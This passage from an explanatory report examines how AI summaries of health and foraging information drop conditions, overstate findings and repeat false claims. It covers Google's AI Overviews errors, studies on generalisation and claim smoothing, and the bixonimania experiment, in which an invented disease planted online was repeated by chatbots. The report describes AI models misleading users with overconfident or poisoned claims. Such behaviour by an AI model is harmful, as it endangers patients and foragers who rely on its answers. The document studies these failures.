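According to the US Food and Drug Administration's Food Code, as cited by Public Citizen, more than 5,000 species of fleshy mushroom grow in North America, and the vast majority have never been tested for toxicity. About 15 are deadly, another 60 are toxic, 36 more are suspect, and at least 40 are toxic only when raw. These groups total about 150 species, or 3%, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the other 97% are safe.

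A summary of South Korea's figures could also overstate the danger. The OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification* records that in September 2026 the country's Rural Development Administration and Korea Forest Service warned against using chatbots or photo apps to judge wild mushrooms. The newspaper 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun), in *‘GPT’도 구분 못하는 야생독버섯…산에서 만나는 버섯, ‘채취 불가’* (2026), reports that 418 of the 2,389 native species, or 17%, are edible. The remaining 83% include many species whose status nobody has confirmed, so "83% are poisonous" would be an unfaithful summary, even though it errs on the side of caution.

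Even for a well-studied species, "edible" usually comes with conditions. Honey mushrooms need thorough cooking, and puffballs are edible only when young. The edible Caesar's amanita closely resembles the death cap. *Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical manual chapter by O'Malley and O'Malley, adds that the toxicity of a single species can vary with where and when people pick it. A summary that reduces all this to "edible" leaves out the information readers need to stay safe.

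Folklore offers simple rules where documentation is thin, and chatbots can repeat them. A chatbot called Mushroom Guide, which its makers promoted as using data from the Audubon Society, a nature organisation, told Claypool that a red mushroom's striking looks were a warning that it was toxic. Bright colours do not indicate whether a mushroom is toxic, and foragers recommend several brightly coloured species to beginners.

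Mistakes can also take a long time to discover. The poison in the death cap causes vomiting and diarrhoea after 6 to 12 hours, then often a day or two of apparent recovery while it damages the liver. Symptoms of deadly webcap poisoning may not begin for one or two weeks, by which time the toxin has left the body and the patient may not think of the mushrooms. Such delays help explain how people can go on thinking a dangerous species is edible for decades. Scientific names also change, so a search under one name may miss work published under another. For example, mycologists have proposed moving the edible blewits from the genus *Lepista* to *Collybia*.

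Official-looking numbers also need checking. Public Citizen reports 133,700 mushroom poisonings in the United States between 1999 and 2019, "about 7,428 per year". Over 21 years, the average would be about 6,400 a year; the published average fits a period of 18 years. A chatbot that copied both numbers accurately would still get at least one of them wrong.

To test whether a model summarizes this subject faithfully, researchers would have to give it the species' name and the documents. They might supply the Czech findings and an old guide that lists the crown cup as edible, then check whether the answer includes the disagreement and which source is newer.

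### Field guides of doubtful origin

Beginners have traditionally learned from books, and in 2023 many suspicious mushroom guides appeared on Amazon. One publisher, Qarrar Press, released as many as 30 in a day, none with a named author. Detection software rated samples from the suspicious books as 85% to 100% likely to be machine-written. Amazon eventually limited publishers to three new books a day.

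Claypool bought the Rhode Island volume and found that most of its text matched a website that promotes mushroom supplements. Its introduction came from Wikipedia, and several pages came from a 2014 talk by Dennis Desjardin, a mycologist in San Francisco, at a Pacific food-safety seminar. Claypool concluded that it remained unclear whether AI had written the books, because detection software is unreliable.

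Copying may mislead a search engine as much as invention does, since repeating one supplement seller's page in a guide for every state can make its claims look widely accepted. Copied advice may also be wrong for the region a guide covers. Advice from a Pacific seminar may be sound for California but wrong for Rhode Island, where other lookalikes grow, and a chatbot that faithfully summarised the Rhode Island guide could not detect the error. Some contamination does involve invention. The forager and cookery writer Alan Bergo found that manuscripts by new foraging writers cited books by fictitious authors alongside reputable ones. None of this evidence shows a chatbot drawing on one of these guides, although a later section describes chatbots repeating claims from a deliberately false source about a disease.

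### Poisonings, false alarms and what the counts can show

*Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that French specialists suspect AI identification is behind a jump in poisonings in autumn 2026. *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) reports 700 cases between the start of September and late October, but that count covers all mushroom poisonings, and a good mushroom season can also raise it. Mushroom poisoning was also common in China without Doubao's involvement. *Mushroom Poisoning Outbreaks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) reports that the national disease-control agency investigated 599 incidents in 2024. A handful of news stories provides little evidence of how much AI adds to these numbers.

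French poison centres also have to handle calls from people who are probably fine. *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (Boursorama, 2026) describes thousands of callers since the summer who became anxious after a quick AI search about something like eating mouldy food. *À cause de l'IA, les centres antipoison sont saturés* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports that activity at some centres has doubled since Google's AI Overviews reached France, often over very minor concerns. Without the answers these callers read, we cannot tell whether the summaries exaggerated their sources or repeated pages that were already alarming. Either way, the calls compete for the same telephone lines as calls about real poisonings. A safety test that counted only missed dangers would not penalise a chatbot for these false alarms.

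## Google's health summaries and the loss of conditions and exceptions

In early January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of the health advice in Google's AI Overviews. Its reporters ran medical searches and showed the summaries to charities, medical experts and patient-information groups, as Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* recounts. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called "completely incorrect". Another listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. A search for the normal range of liver blood tests returned "masses of numbers, little context", as the Guardian put it in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*. That summary did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.

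Hospitals and charities publish a great deal about all of these subjects, so a general shortage of documents can't explain the errors. The summaries left out specific information about who the advice applied to and who it could harm.

The Guardian collected examples rather than a random sample, so its investigation gives no error rate. Its reporters also found that repeating a search could produce a different summary, drawn from different sources, which makes any one answer hard to check later.

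### Google's reply, and what has happened since

Google first replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that, from what it could assess, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It later told Gizmodo that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. The company said it works on broad improvements where summaries "miss some context".

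The charities could accept much of this and still object. Seo and colleagues' audit showed that a link to a famous hospital may not support the sentence beside it. Calling advice "not inaccurate" is a weak defence if the advice is right for most people but dangerous for some. The phrase "miss some context" comes closest to the charities' complaint, but it can understate the loss, because the missing context on a page about diet may be the half of the sentence that identifies which patients should do the opposite.

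By Sunday 11 January, Google had removed the summaries for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. When Gizmodo tried them the following Tuesday, it got short extracts from ordinary search results. Such extracts keep the source's wording, but they can still end before a condition is stated. Slightly reworded searches could still trigger a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Google declined to comment on individual removals. In Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, a search for vaginal cancer symptoms still produced a summary, but it now made the distinction about Pap tests.

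The feature reached France on 22 July 2026, according to Mendès France's *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, which also reports a test from that October in which all 24 summaries recommended a book on Lyme disease by Christian Perronne. None carried a warning, although a Paris hospital group had dismissed Perronne as a head of department in 2020 and 24 learned societies reject the book's idea of chronic Lyme disease. In Britain, 115 health charities and organisations have signed an open letter about AI-generated health information, according to Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*.

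Outsiders still can't count the cases in which AI health guidance hurts someone. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that no record of these cases exists outside the platform and that users have no way to report them.

### Should people with pancreatic cancer avoid fat?

The pancreas makes enzymes that digest food, including fat. A tumour can reduce the supply of these enzymes, so fatty meals may cause discomfort and diarrhoea. The disease also makes many patients lose weight. A patient can eat less fat, or take replacement enzymes and keep eating fat for its calories.

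Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* recommends the enzymes and tells patients that they don't need to avoid any food because of the disease. It advises those who have lost weight to choose full-fat milk, yoghurt and butter and avoid low-fat products. The charity updated the page in May 2026, after the investigation. "Avoid high-fat foods" is therefore the opposite of the charity's advice for a patient who is losing weight, and an unnecessary restriction for one whose weight is stable. Jewell said that following the summary could leave people too unwell for treatment, and specialists quoted in Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) said it could increase the risk of dying from the disease.

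Google defended this summary in more detail than the others. It told Tom's Guide that the summary accurately cited Johns Hopkins University and a pancreatic cancer organisation that cites Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital. Google did not specify which pages it meant, but two fit its description.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Pancreatic Cancer Nutrition* warns that "fried, greasy and fatty foods" may upset digestion and raise the risk of heart disease. The warning appears under the heading "Include healthy fats", with a list that includes olive oil and fatty fish. Let's Win's *What to Eat—and What to Avoid—When You Have Pancreatic Cancer* (2024), which quotes a dietitian at Cedars-Sinai, recommends the same kinds of fat for adding calories without bulk. If these were the cited pages, a flat instruction to avoid high-fat foods contradicts both, because it would rule out olive oil, which is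 almost pure fat.

But the summary may have included qualifications. Google said it went into detail about different types of fatty food, so the sentence that alarmed the charity could have been only the opening of a text that followed its sources closely.

Johns Hopkins lists low-fat milk, yoghurt and cheese among its suggested proteins, but Pancreatic Cancer UK tells patients who have lost weight to avoid low-fat food. Even a perfect summary of the Johns Hopkins page would therefore not have satisfied the charity, and a summary that cites a reputable source could still endanger a patient.

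Other pages that the search might have found differ in instructive ways, though nobody has shown that the summary used any of them:

- **The same advice.** Blood Cancer United's *How do I make the best food choices throughout cancer treatment?* tells people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fried, greasy and fatty foods, then lists healthy fats to eat. UCLA Health puts high-fat meats and cheeses on a list of things to avoid.
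- **The advice with a condition.** AICR, the American Institute for Cancer Research, limits it to "some individuals", those whose pancreas no longer makes enough enzymes, and adds that replacement enzymes often resolve the symptoms.

The warning is close to what Blood Cancer United says, but it leaves out a condition that appears on AICR's page. Whether the model dropped a condition therefore depends on which page it used, and readers can't tell that from the wording alone.

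### One range for every liver

Liver blood tests usually include ALT, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when the liver is damaged. Cleveland Clinic gives a normal range of 10 to 40 units per litre for adult men and 4 to 19 for adult women. A reading of 30 is therefore normal for a man but well above the range for a woman, who could mistake it for normal if a summary gave only "10 to 40".

Nobody has identified the pages behind Google's summary, so it is unknown whether the summary dropped this distinction or its sources never made it. Some pages publish one set of numbers with a general caution. Max Healthcare, for example, follows its table with a note that ranges vary with the laboratory, age and sex. A model that copied the table and left out the note would produce something close to what the Guardian described. But the source may not have mentioned ethnicity or nationality either, in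 which case the model didn't drop them.

The liver summary could also mislead by omitting that normal results do not rule out serious liver disease. *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026) describes the danger that seriously ill patients would conclude they were healthy. A summary that gave the correct range for every age and sex could still leave out this warning.

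The Pap test case looks different from the earlier ones, because the summary took a true statement about screening for cervical cancer and attached it to vaginal cancer. Vaginal cancer is much rarer, and pages on gynaecological cancers often cover both, so the model may have applied a sentence about cervical cancer to vaginal cancer. This would be the same sort of confusion that sends a search for Skarn Fell to Scafell. That explanation is a guess, since the source pages are unknown here as well.

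In the Guardian's report, Stephen Buckley of the charity Mind said that some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice", but the type of fault is unclear without the summaries themselves.

### How general advice displaces an exception

We don't know which pages Google's summaries drew on, so the following account of how the summaries could have gone wrong is an inference. It uses steps that researchers have observed in other systems.

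A search is less likely to retrieve an exception than general advice, because exceptions apply to fewer people and appear on fewer pages. Far more pages contain the advice to limit fatty food, which applies to almost everyone, than the advice to cook with butter. If nine retrieved passages warn against greasy food and one recommends full-fat milk after weight loss, the warning looks like the consensus, even though the count doesn't show which advice is right for the person asking.

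An exception may apply to few people in the general population but to many of those who search for the topic. Johns Hopkins Medicine describes some weight loss as normal after a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer. Most people who search for "pancreatic cancer diet" are therefore asking about someone who may well be losing weight, and the general rule is poor advice for them.

Splitting pages into passages can also separate advice from its condition. Pancreatic Cancer UK's suggestion to use high-fat foods in cooking is a bullet point under the heading "What should I eat if I have lost weight?" A system that retrieved the bullet without the heading would make the opposite error, recommending high-fat foods to every patient.

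Conditions are among the easiest words for the model to cut. AICR says that *some* patients need to avoid excess fat *because of enzyme insufficiency*. Without those qualifications, the sentence is shorter, still grammatical, and still true of the patients it was about. A dropped condition is harder for a checker to catch than an added claim, which can be looked up, because the shortened sentence still resembles its source.

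The wording of a question can contribute to the loss of conditions and exceptions. "What foods should I avoid?" implies that there are some, so a summary that names a few seems more responsive than one that says there are none. Pancreatic Cancer UK's page has that question as a heading and answers that there are none. Searchers also rarely mention their weight, sex or age, so a safe answer has to give the rule for each group, but a short answer has room for only one.

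An accuracy score averaged over all readers would barely reflect the harm done by leaving out a condition. Suppose a piece of advice is right for 95 readers in 100 and harmful to the other five. A summary that omits the condition excluding those five would still score 95%. So Google's claim that the "vast majority" of its summaries are accurate is compatible with the charities' claim that some are dangerous.

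### What happens when the model has the whole text

Controlled experiments remove most of these unknowns. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, gave models scientific texts to summarise and compared the summaries' conclusions with those of the originals. The models were given the texts directly, with every condition included, so a search step could not explain any omissions.

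The study used 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from four multidisciplinary or psychology journals, and 100 full-length articles reporting clinical studies. The 4,900 summaries came from ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 70B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. All ten are now old. None is a Google model, so the results are evidence about how language models summarise, but not direct evidence about AI Overviews.

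Two coders marked each original and each summary as "generalized" or "restricted". A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed closely. A conclusion counted as generalised if it did any of three things:

- **It became generic**, describing a whole category with no quantity attached. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks, at two stated doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The doses and the 26 weeks had gone.
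- **It moved from the past tense to the present.** Researchers found that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" it. (This also turns an association into a cause, which is arguably the worse change.)
- **It became a recommendation.** An abstract said that its findings supported a Mediterranean diet for people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

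The last example is borderline, since "supporting the use of" a diet is already close to recommending it. Changes of tense can also be harmless. A reader who wants to know whether coffee causes extra heartbeats loses little when "did not result in" more of them becomes "does not significantly increase" them. Conversely, a summary that omitted a dose but kept the past tense and the reference to the participants could be scored as restricted. The score therefore counts some trivial changes and probably misses some dangerous ones. It also measures only faithfulness to the original, because Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask whether a broader conclusion might be true.

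With all models combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts, but the models differed greatly. The table gives the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Simple request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
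| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

Errors in the cautious direction were much rarer in the newer models. Given the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed three.

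Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that Claude's summaries did not show the tendency, which is slightly stronger than their data support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised twice as often as the abstracts did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their finding that newer models did worse also has exceptions, since ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo on these abstracts.

Medical experts had already summarised the 100 full-length articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and the human comparison used these summaries. They did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together as in the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison is demanding because specialists write *Journal Watch* for other specialists. A university press office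 promoting a discovery might have produced summaries closer to the chatbots'.

### Asking for accuracy made it worse

Peters and Chin-Yee tried asking the model to be careful, using a prompt that included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly double those with a simple request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling them does not double the share of bad summaries. If a model generalised in 50% of its summaries, an odds ratio of 1.90 would raise that share to about 66%, with a range of 53% to 77% across the interval. Readers could easily take the paper's phrase "about twice as likely" to mean a larger increase.

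The evidence for the effect is moderate. The result narrowly passed the study's significance threshold (p = 0.020, against a limit of 0.025), and it rests on one wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the opposite effect, falling from 31% to 24%. But DeepSeek's rise from 46% to 87% is too large to dismiss.

Nobody knows why the instruction had this effect. Peters and Chin-Yee compare it to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but say this has yet to be tested. Another possibility is that the instruction was too vague. "Effective and safe" is not obviously an inaccuracy, and the prompt contained nothing about doses, time limits or patient groups. (A later section describes models that strengthened claims even when told to stay within the source.) Asking the model to work "step by step" made no significant difference overall. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the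 output is, reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but most people who use a chatbot or a search engine can't change that setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may reward models for generalising. Companies tune models on the ratings of human judges, who may prefer a confident answer that applies to everyone over a precise one with many limits. This explanation would fit the loss of conditions in health summaries, but the experiment did not test it.

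### Newer models, many sources

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested newer systems for a related failure they call "smoothing". A smoothed conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. Their systems searched for many documents and wrote long reports, so the study is not a replication of the earlier one.

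The method uses two AI agents to check each main conclusion in a report. One searches the cited documents for support, and the other searches for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A judge model then compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

Every system produced such conclusions. Across four sets of research questions, they made up 25% to 27% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6, 45% to 54% of those from Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summarising science, but here GPT Sol 5.6 did better than Claude. The tasks differ too much to show that the order has reversed, but advice about which brand to trust does go out of date.

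These rates are probably too high. A human annotator who scored 73 of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge model's verdicts of 3 or more. Most of the published examples also concern AI research, where overstatement rarely harms anyone's health.

The study's best clue to the cause is that the systems read little of what they cited. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited and otherwise worked from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. An extract that short could easily include a page's general rule and leave out its exception.

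Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. For Sonnet 5, the share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 61% to 51% with the documents alone and to 44% with the instructions alone. With both, it fell to 25%, and Luna's share fell from 29% to 12%. Unlike the earlier request for accuracy, these instructions reduced the share of misleading conclusions, and they reduced it most when the model also had the text stating the limits. The revised reports often kept the same main conclusions and added the conditions from their sources.

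## An invented disease that chatbots described as real

Unlike the subjects that Google's health summaries got wrong, which had plenty of good pages, bixonimania had none because it is an invented disease. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made it up in early 2024. She put it online to see whether chatbots would repeat it, and they did within about a month.

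Supposedly, blue light from screens caused the condition, which turned the eyelids pink and made the eyes sore. According to La Nación (2026), Osmanovic Thunström wanted the name to sound ridiculous to any doctor, since "mania" is a psychiatric term. In Feltman's Scientific American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. She expected some filter to stop it.

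### What the chatbots could have read

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Two posts about bixonimania appear on Medium, a blogging site |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake preprint (a paper posted without peer review) goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second fake preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A dermatology article cites the second preprint |
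| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts that article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

By the reported dates, the earliest chatbot answers about bixonimania came before either preprint on the invented disease. The usual account, as in Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, attributes the answers to these two preprints, which were full of obvious jokes. Kumar's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, and NDTV dates Gemini's to the same day. The team submitted the first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), on 15 April. If Kumar's date is right, only the blog posts were available when Copilot answered. AI Central's *Bixonimania* dates those posts to March.

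Some answers also reveal more about their origin than others. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", which a model could write about any unfamiliar disease name. Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", which the name does not suggest, so it had either found a blog post or taken the cause from the question. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some questions named the disease and others described eyelids discoloured by blue light.

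Perplexity's answer that the disease affects one person in 90,000 matches the first preprint's abstract. This is weak evidence that Perplexity used the preprint, because one of the blog posts, titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", may have given the same number. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, on a nursing website, says Perplexity claimed there were 90,000 sufferers worldwide. That wording may be an error, but the two figures are equivalent for a world population of 8.1 billion. Smithsonian magazine and La Nación quote the chatbots without the links that accompanied the answers, so it is unclear whether any of the chatbots cited a preprint.

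The April answers more likely came from a live web search than from training data, which would make them grounded summaries of one or two blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström's explanation centres on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. But developers collect training text months before they release a model, so four weeks is very little time for text to reach a chatbot that way.

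Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that when she described symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. According to the nursing website's headline, ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to Thousands", but the article contains no count of such diagnoses.

### A faithful summary of a false page

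The first preprint admits the hoax repeatedly. Its results section calls 92% accuracy an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up", and its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature". The acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports recruiting "fifty made-up individuals" and lists the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as its funder. Neither abstract includes any of these admissions.

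Suppose a chatbot writes, "Bixonimania is a rare disorder that turns the eyelids pink." If the chatbot was given only the first preprint's abstract, the sentence is faithful to its source but false. If it was given the full paper, the sentence is unfaithful, because the paper also states that the disease is fictional. A claim-by-claim scorer would probably pass the sentence in both cases, since the paper's introduction repeats the abstract's description.

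Checking for contradictions as well as support would catch the second case but not the first, because nothing in the abstract contradicts the sentence. Someone determined to deceive readers would have left out Osmanovic Thunström's admissions, and then even the whole paper would have supported the false summary.

Attribution would help. The sentence "Two preprints that nobody has reviewed describe a condition they call bixonimania" is true and faithful to the preprints. The server gave the necessary warning by stating that the version was not peer-reviewed. A worried patient might still conclude that the disease was probably real, but would at least know how little evidence supported it.

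### Five documents with one origin

A blog post about an invented disease has no accurate pages to compete with, whereas a false post about conjunctivitis would have thousands. No page matches a search for the made-up name better than the post that introduced it. Misleading a search engine this way is easier than flooding a shop with generated foraging books. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that she had made little effort and had run no mass campaign.

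A real journal then published a paper that described the disease as real. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. Its discussion section calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, cites the second preprint, and adds that research on the mechanism "is underway". The preprint's abstract said only that further research "is warranted", so this human-written summary made a stronger claim than its source. The journal retracted the paper, citing three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease" (*Retraction*, 2026). Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagree with the decision.

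By the end of 2024, a search could find two blog posts, two preprints and a peer-reviewed article, all of which depended on one person's invention. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made chatbots treat the disease as better established, but she gives no figures from before and after its publication.

A source that copies another does not corroborate it. If one source in 20 were wrong about whether a disease exists, two sources that reached their conclusions independently would both be wrong only once in 400 times, but if the second copied the first, the chance would still be one in 20. Corroboration would have to come from a source with its own evidence, such as a different clinic describing its own patients.

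Checking the references would also have exposed the hoax. Three of the second preprint's nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, the year before Osmanovic Thunström's team introduced the disease. A search system that tried to open these references should not have found them.

Requiring a second independent source for every disease would be too strict, however. The only evidence for a real but extremely rare disease may be one clinic's account of a single family, and a chatbot that rejected that account would wrongly deny that the disease exists. A better answer would describe the disease and state that all the evidence comes from one group.

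### When there is nothing to find

The bixonimania test used one word and a few chatbots, and the published accounts don't give the rate of cautious answers. Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench test provides rates for a simpler situation, in which no documents about the subject exist and the model answers from memory.

Jung and Gonen took real terms and names from 17 datasets, cut them up and recombined the parts. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", for example, and the medical terms include "hemophilia lymphoma" and "Convulorrhea". They discarded any result that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which left 62,411 invented terms and names. The collection ends in 2023, so bixonimania would have passed this filter.

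They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated. A judge model decided whether each answer was an abstention, and every other answer counted as a hallucination. On the full test, six small open models failed to abstain on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning. Their overall hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

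Jung and Gonen gave smaller sets to other models, 21 in all. The table shows how often some of them failed to abstain on about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
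| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |

Models invented far more when asked what something was than when asked whether it existed, and someone who has just read about a disease is more likely to ask what it is. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did no better on invented names of events, works and places when asked directly whether they existed (29.3% against 28.6%). Medical training cut one small model's rate of invention on medical terms from 90% to 47% but raised another's from 67% to 76%. All of these models are now well behind the best ones.

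The scoring is sometimes harsh. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis", and levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model that explained the term as a rash caused by levamisole would fail despite making a sensible guess. The scoring is also sometimes too generous, because an abstention can contain errors. Of the 64 abstentions Jung and Gonen read, 11 included false claims about related subjects.

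The correlation described earlier, between abstaining on invented terms and abstaining on rare real ones, rests on 64 combinations of model, question and dataset and leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained. "Rare" here means appearing no more than 15 times in the collection. The correlation also covers only whether a model answers, and an answer about a rare disease may be right.

Web search often helps models decline to describe PhantomBench's terms, but it could have had the opposite effect with bixonimania by providing a page to summarise when a model had no other information about the disease.

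### Would people have been deceived too?

Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* treats the hoax as a lesson about people as well as machines, and the dermatology article supports that view. Three researchers cited a paper by the fictitious Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name roughly means "the lying loser", and the journal published their article. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers let AI tools compile their references, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

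Anyone who reads the full text of Izgubljenovic and colleagues' first preprint will notice the reference to Starfleet Academy, which a reader of a chatbot's summary has no chance to see. But the server's landing page showed only the abstract, so readers who stopped there also missed the jokes. A specialist could still have noticed that both preprints' abstracts define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The second abstract also mentions skin types "Q and Z", on a scale that doctors number from I to VI.

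People and chatbots are therefore both easy to fool when they read only an extract, as the systems in Singha Roy and colleagues' study usually did. A chatbot's user is worse off than someone reading an abstract, who can scroll down and find the joke, because the user sees a few fluent sentences that give no reason to look further.

A professional format may make the problem worse. According to the nursing website, a study of 20 models found that they elaborated on false medical information more often when it looked like a clinical paper or hospital note than a social media post. Doctors may well have the same weakness, but Osmanovic Thunström's experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether doctors or chatbots are easier to fool.

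### Later answers to the same question

In March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". Tangermann recounts that when asked again a few days later, it said the disease was real. OpenAI replied that its models had become better at giving safe, accurate medical information. La Nación reports that Copilot had begun to say that bixonimania was not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and that Perplexity called it an "emerging term". Both answers sound careful but still suggest that the condition is real.

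Kumar says that after *Nature*'s report, many commercial chatbots answered, "No, you cannot have bixonimania because it is a fictional disease." Kumar attributes the change to the companies updating their databases. But a chatbot that found the *Nature* article through a search would have given the same answer without any change to its model.

Kumar's check predates the current models. Asking them about bixonimania now would reveal little, because many web pages expose the hoax. A fair repeat would require planting a new invented disease where real patients might come across it. Before planting bixonimania, Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients about how to limit the harm.

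## What models do when the source answers only part of the question

An accurate page may answer only part of the question, which is a more ordinary problem than having no accurate page at all, as with bixonimania. The ranger pages for Mount Shasta recommended extra water without giving an amount, and the Skarn Fell notice doesn't mention snow.

A model asked about snow on Skarn Fell can respond in three main ways. It can answer that the notice doesn't cover snow, which researchers call *abstention*. It can fill in the missing information from its training data. Or it can claim without evidence that there is no snow, an error known as *premise denial*. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often models do each.

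### Three questions at once

Mohammadi built 30 small test cases by pairing each of five three-part questions with six versions of a reference text. The questions are about UK immigration, international education and software. One asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is high enough. For each question, three versions of the text cover a single part, one covers the first two, one covers the first and third, and one covers all three. In total, the texts cover 50 parts and leave 40 uncovered.

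Mohammadi designed the partial texts to lead the model to a conclusion they don't support. In a case about the surcharge that visa holders pay for healthcare, one text states that the applicant must pay and that family members have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, but it doesn't explain what the payment covers. The conclusion "So healthcare is free for all of you" is therefore unsupported, though it seems to follow.

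Two models, claude-haiku-4-5 and llama3.1:8b, answered every case five times, and a judge model marked the answer to each part of the question separately. Saying nothing about a part the source didn't cover counted as correct. An unsupported claim still counted as unsupported if it was hedged, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on X".

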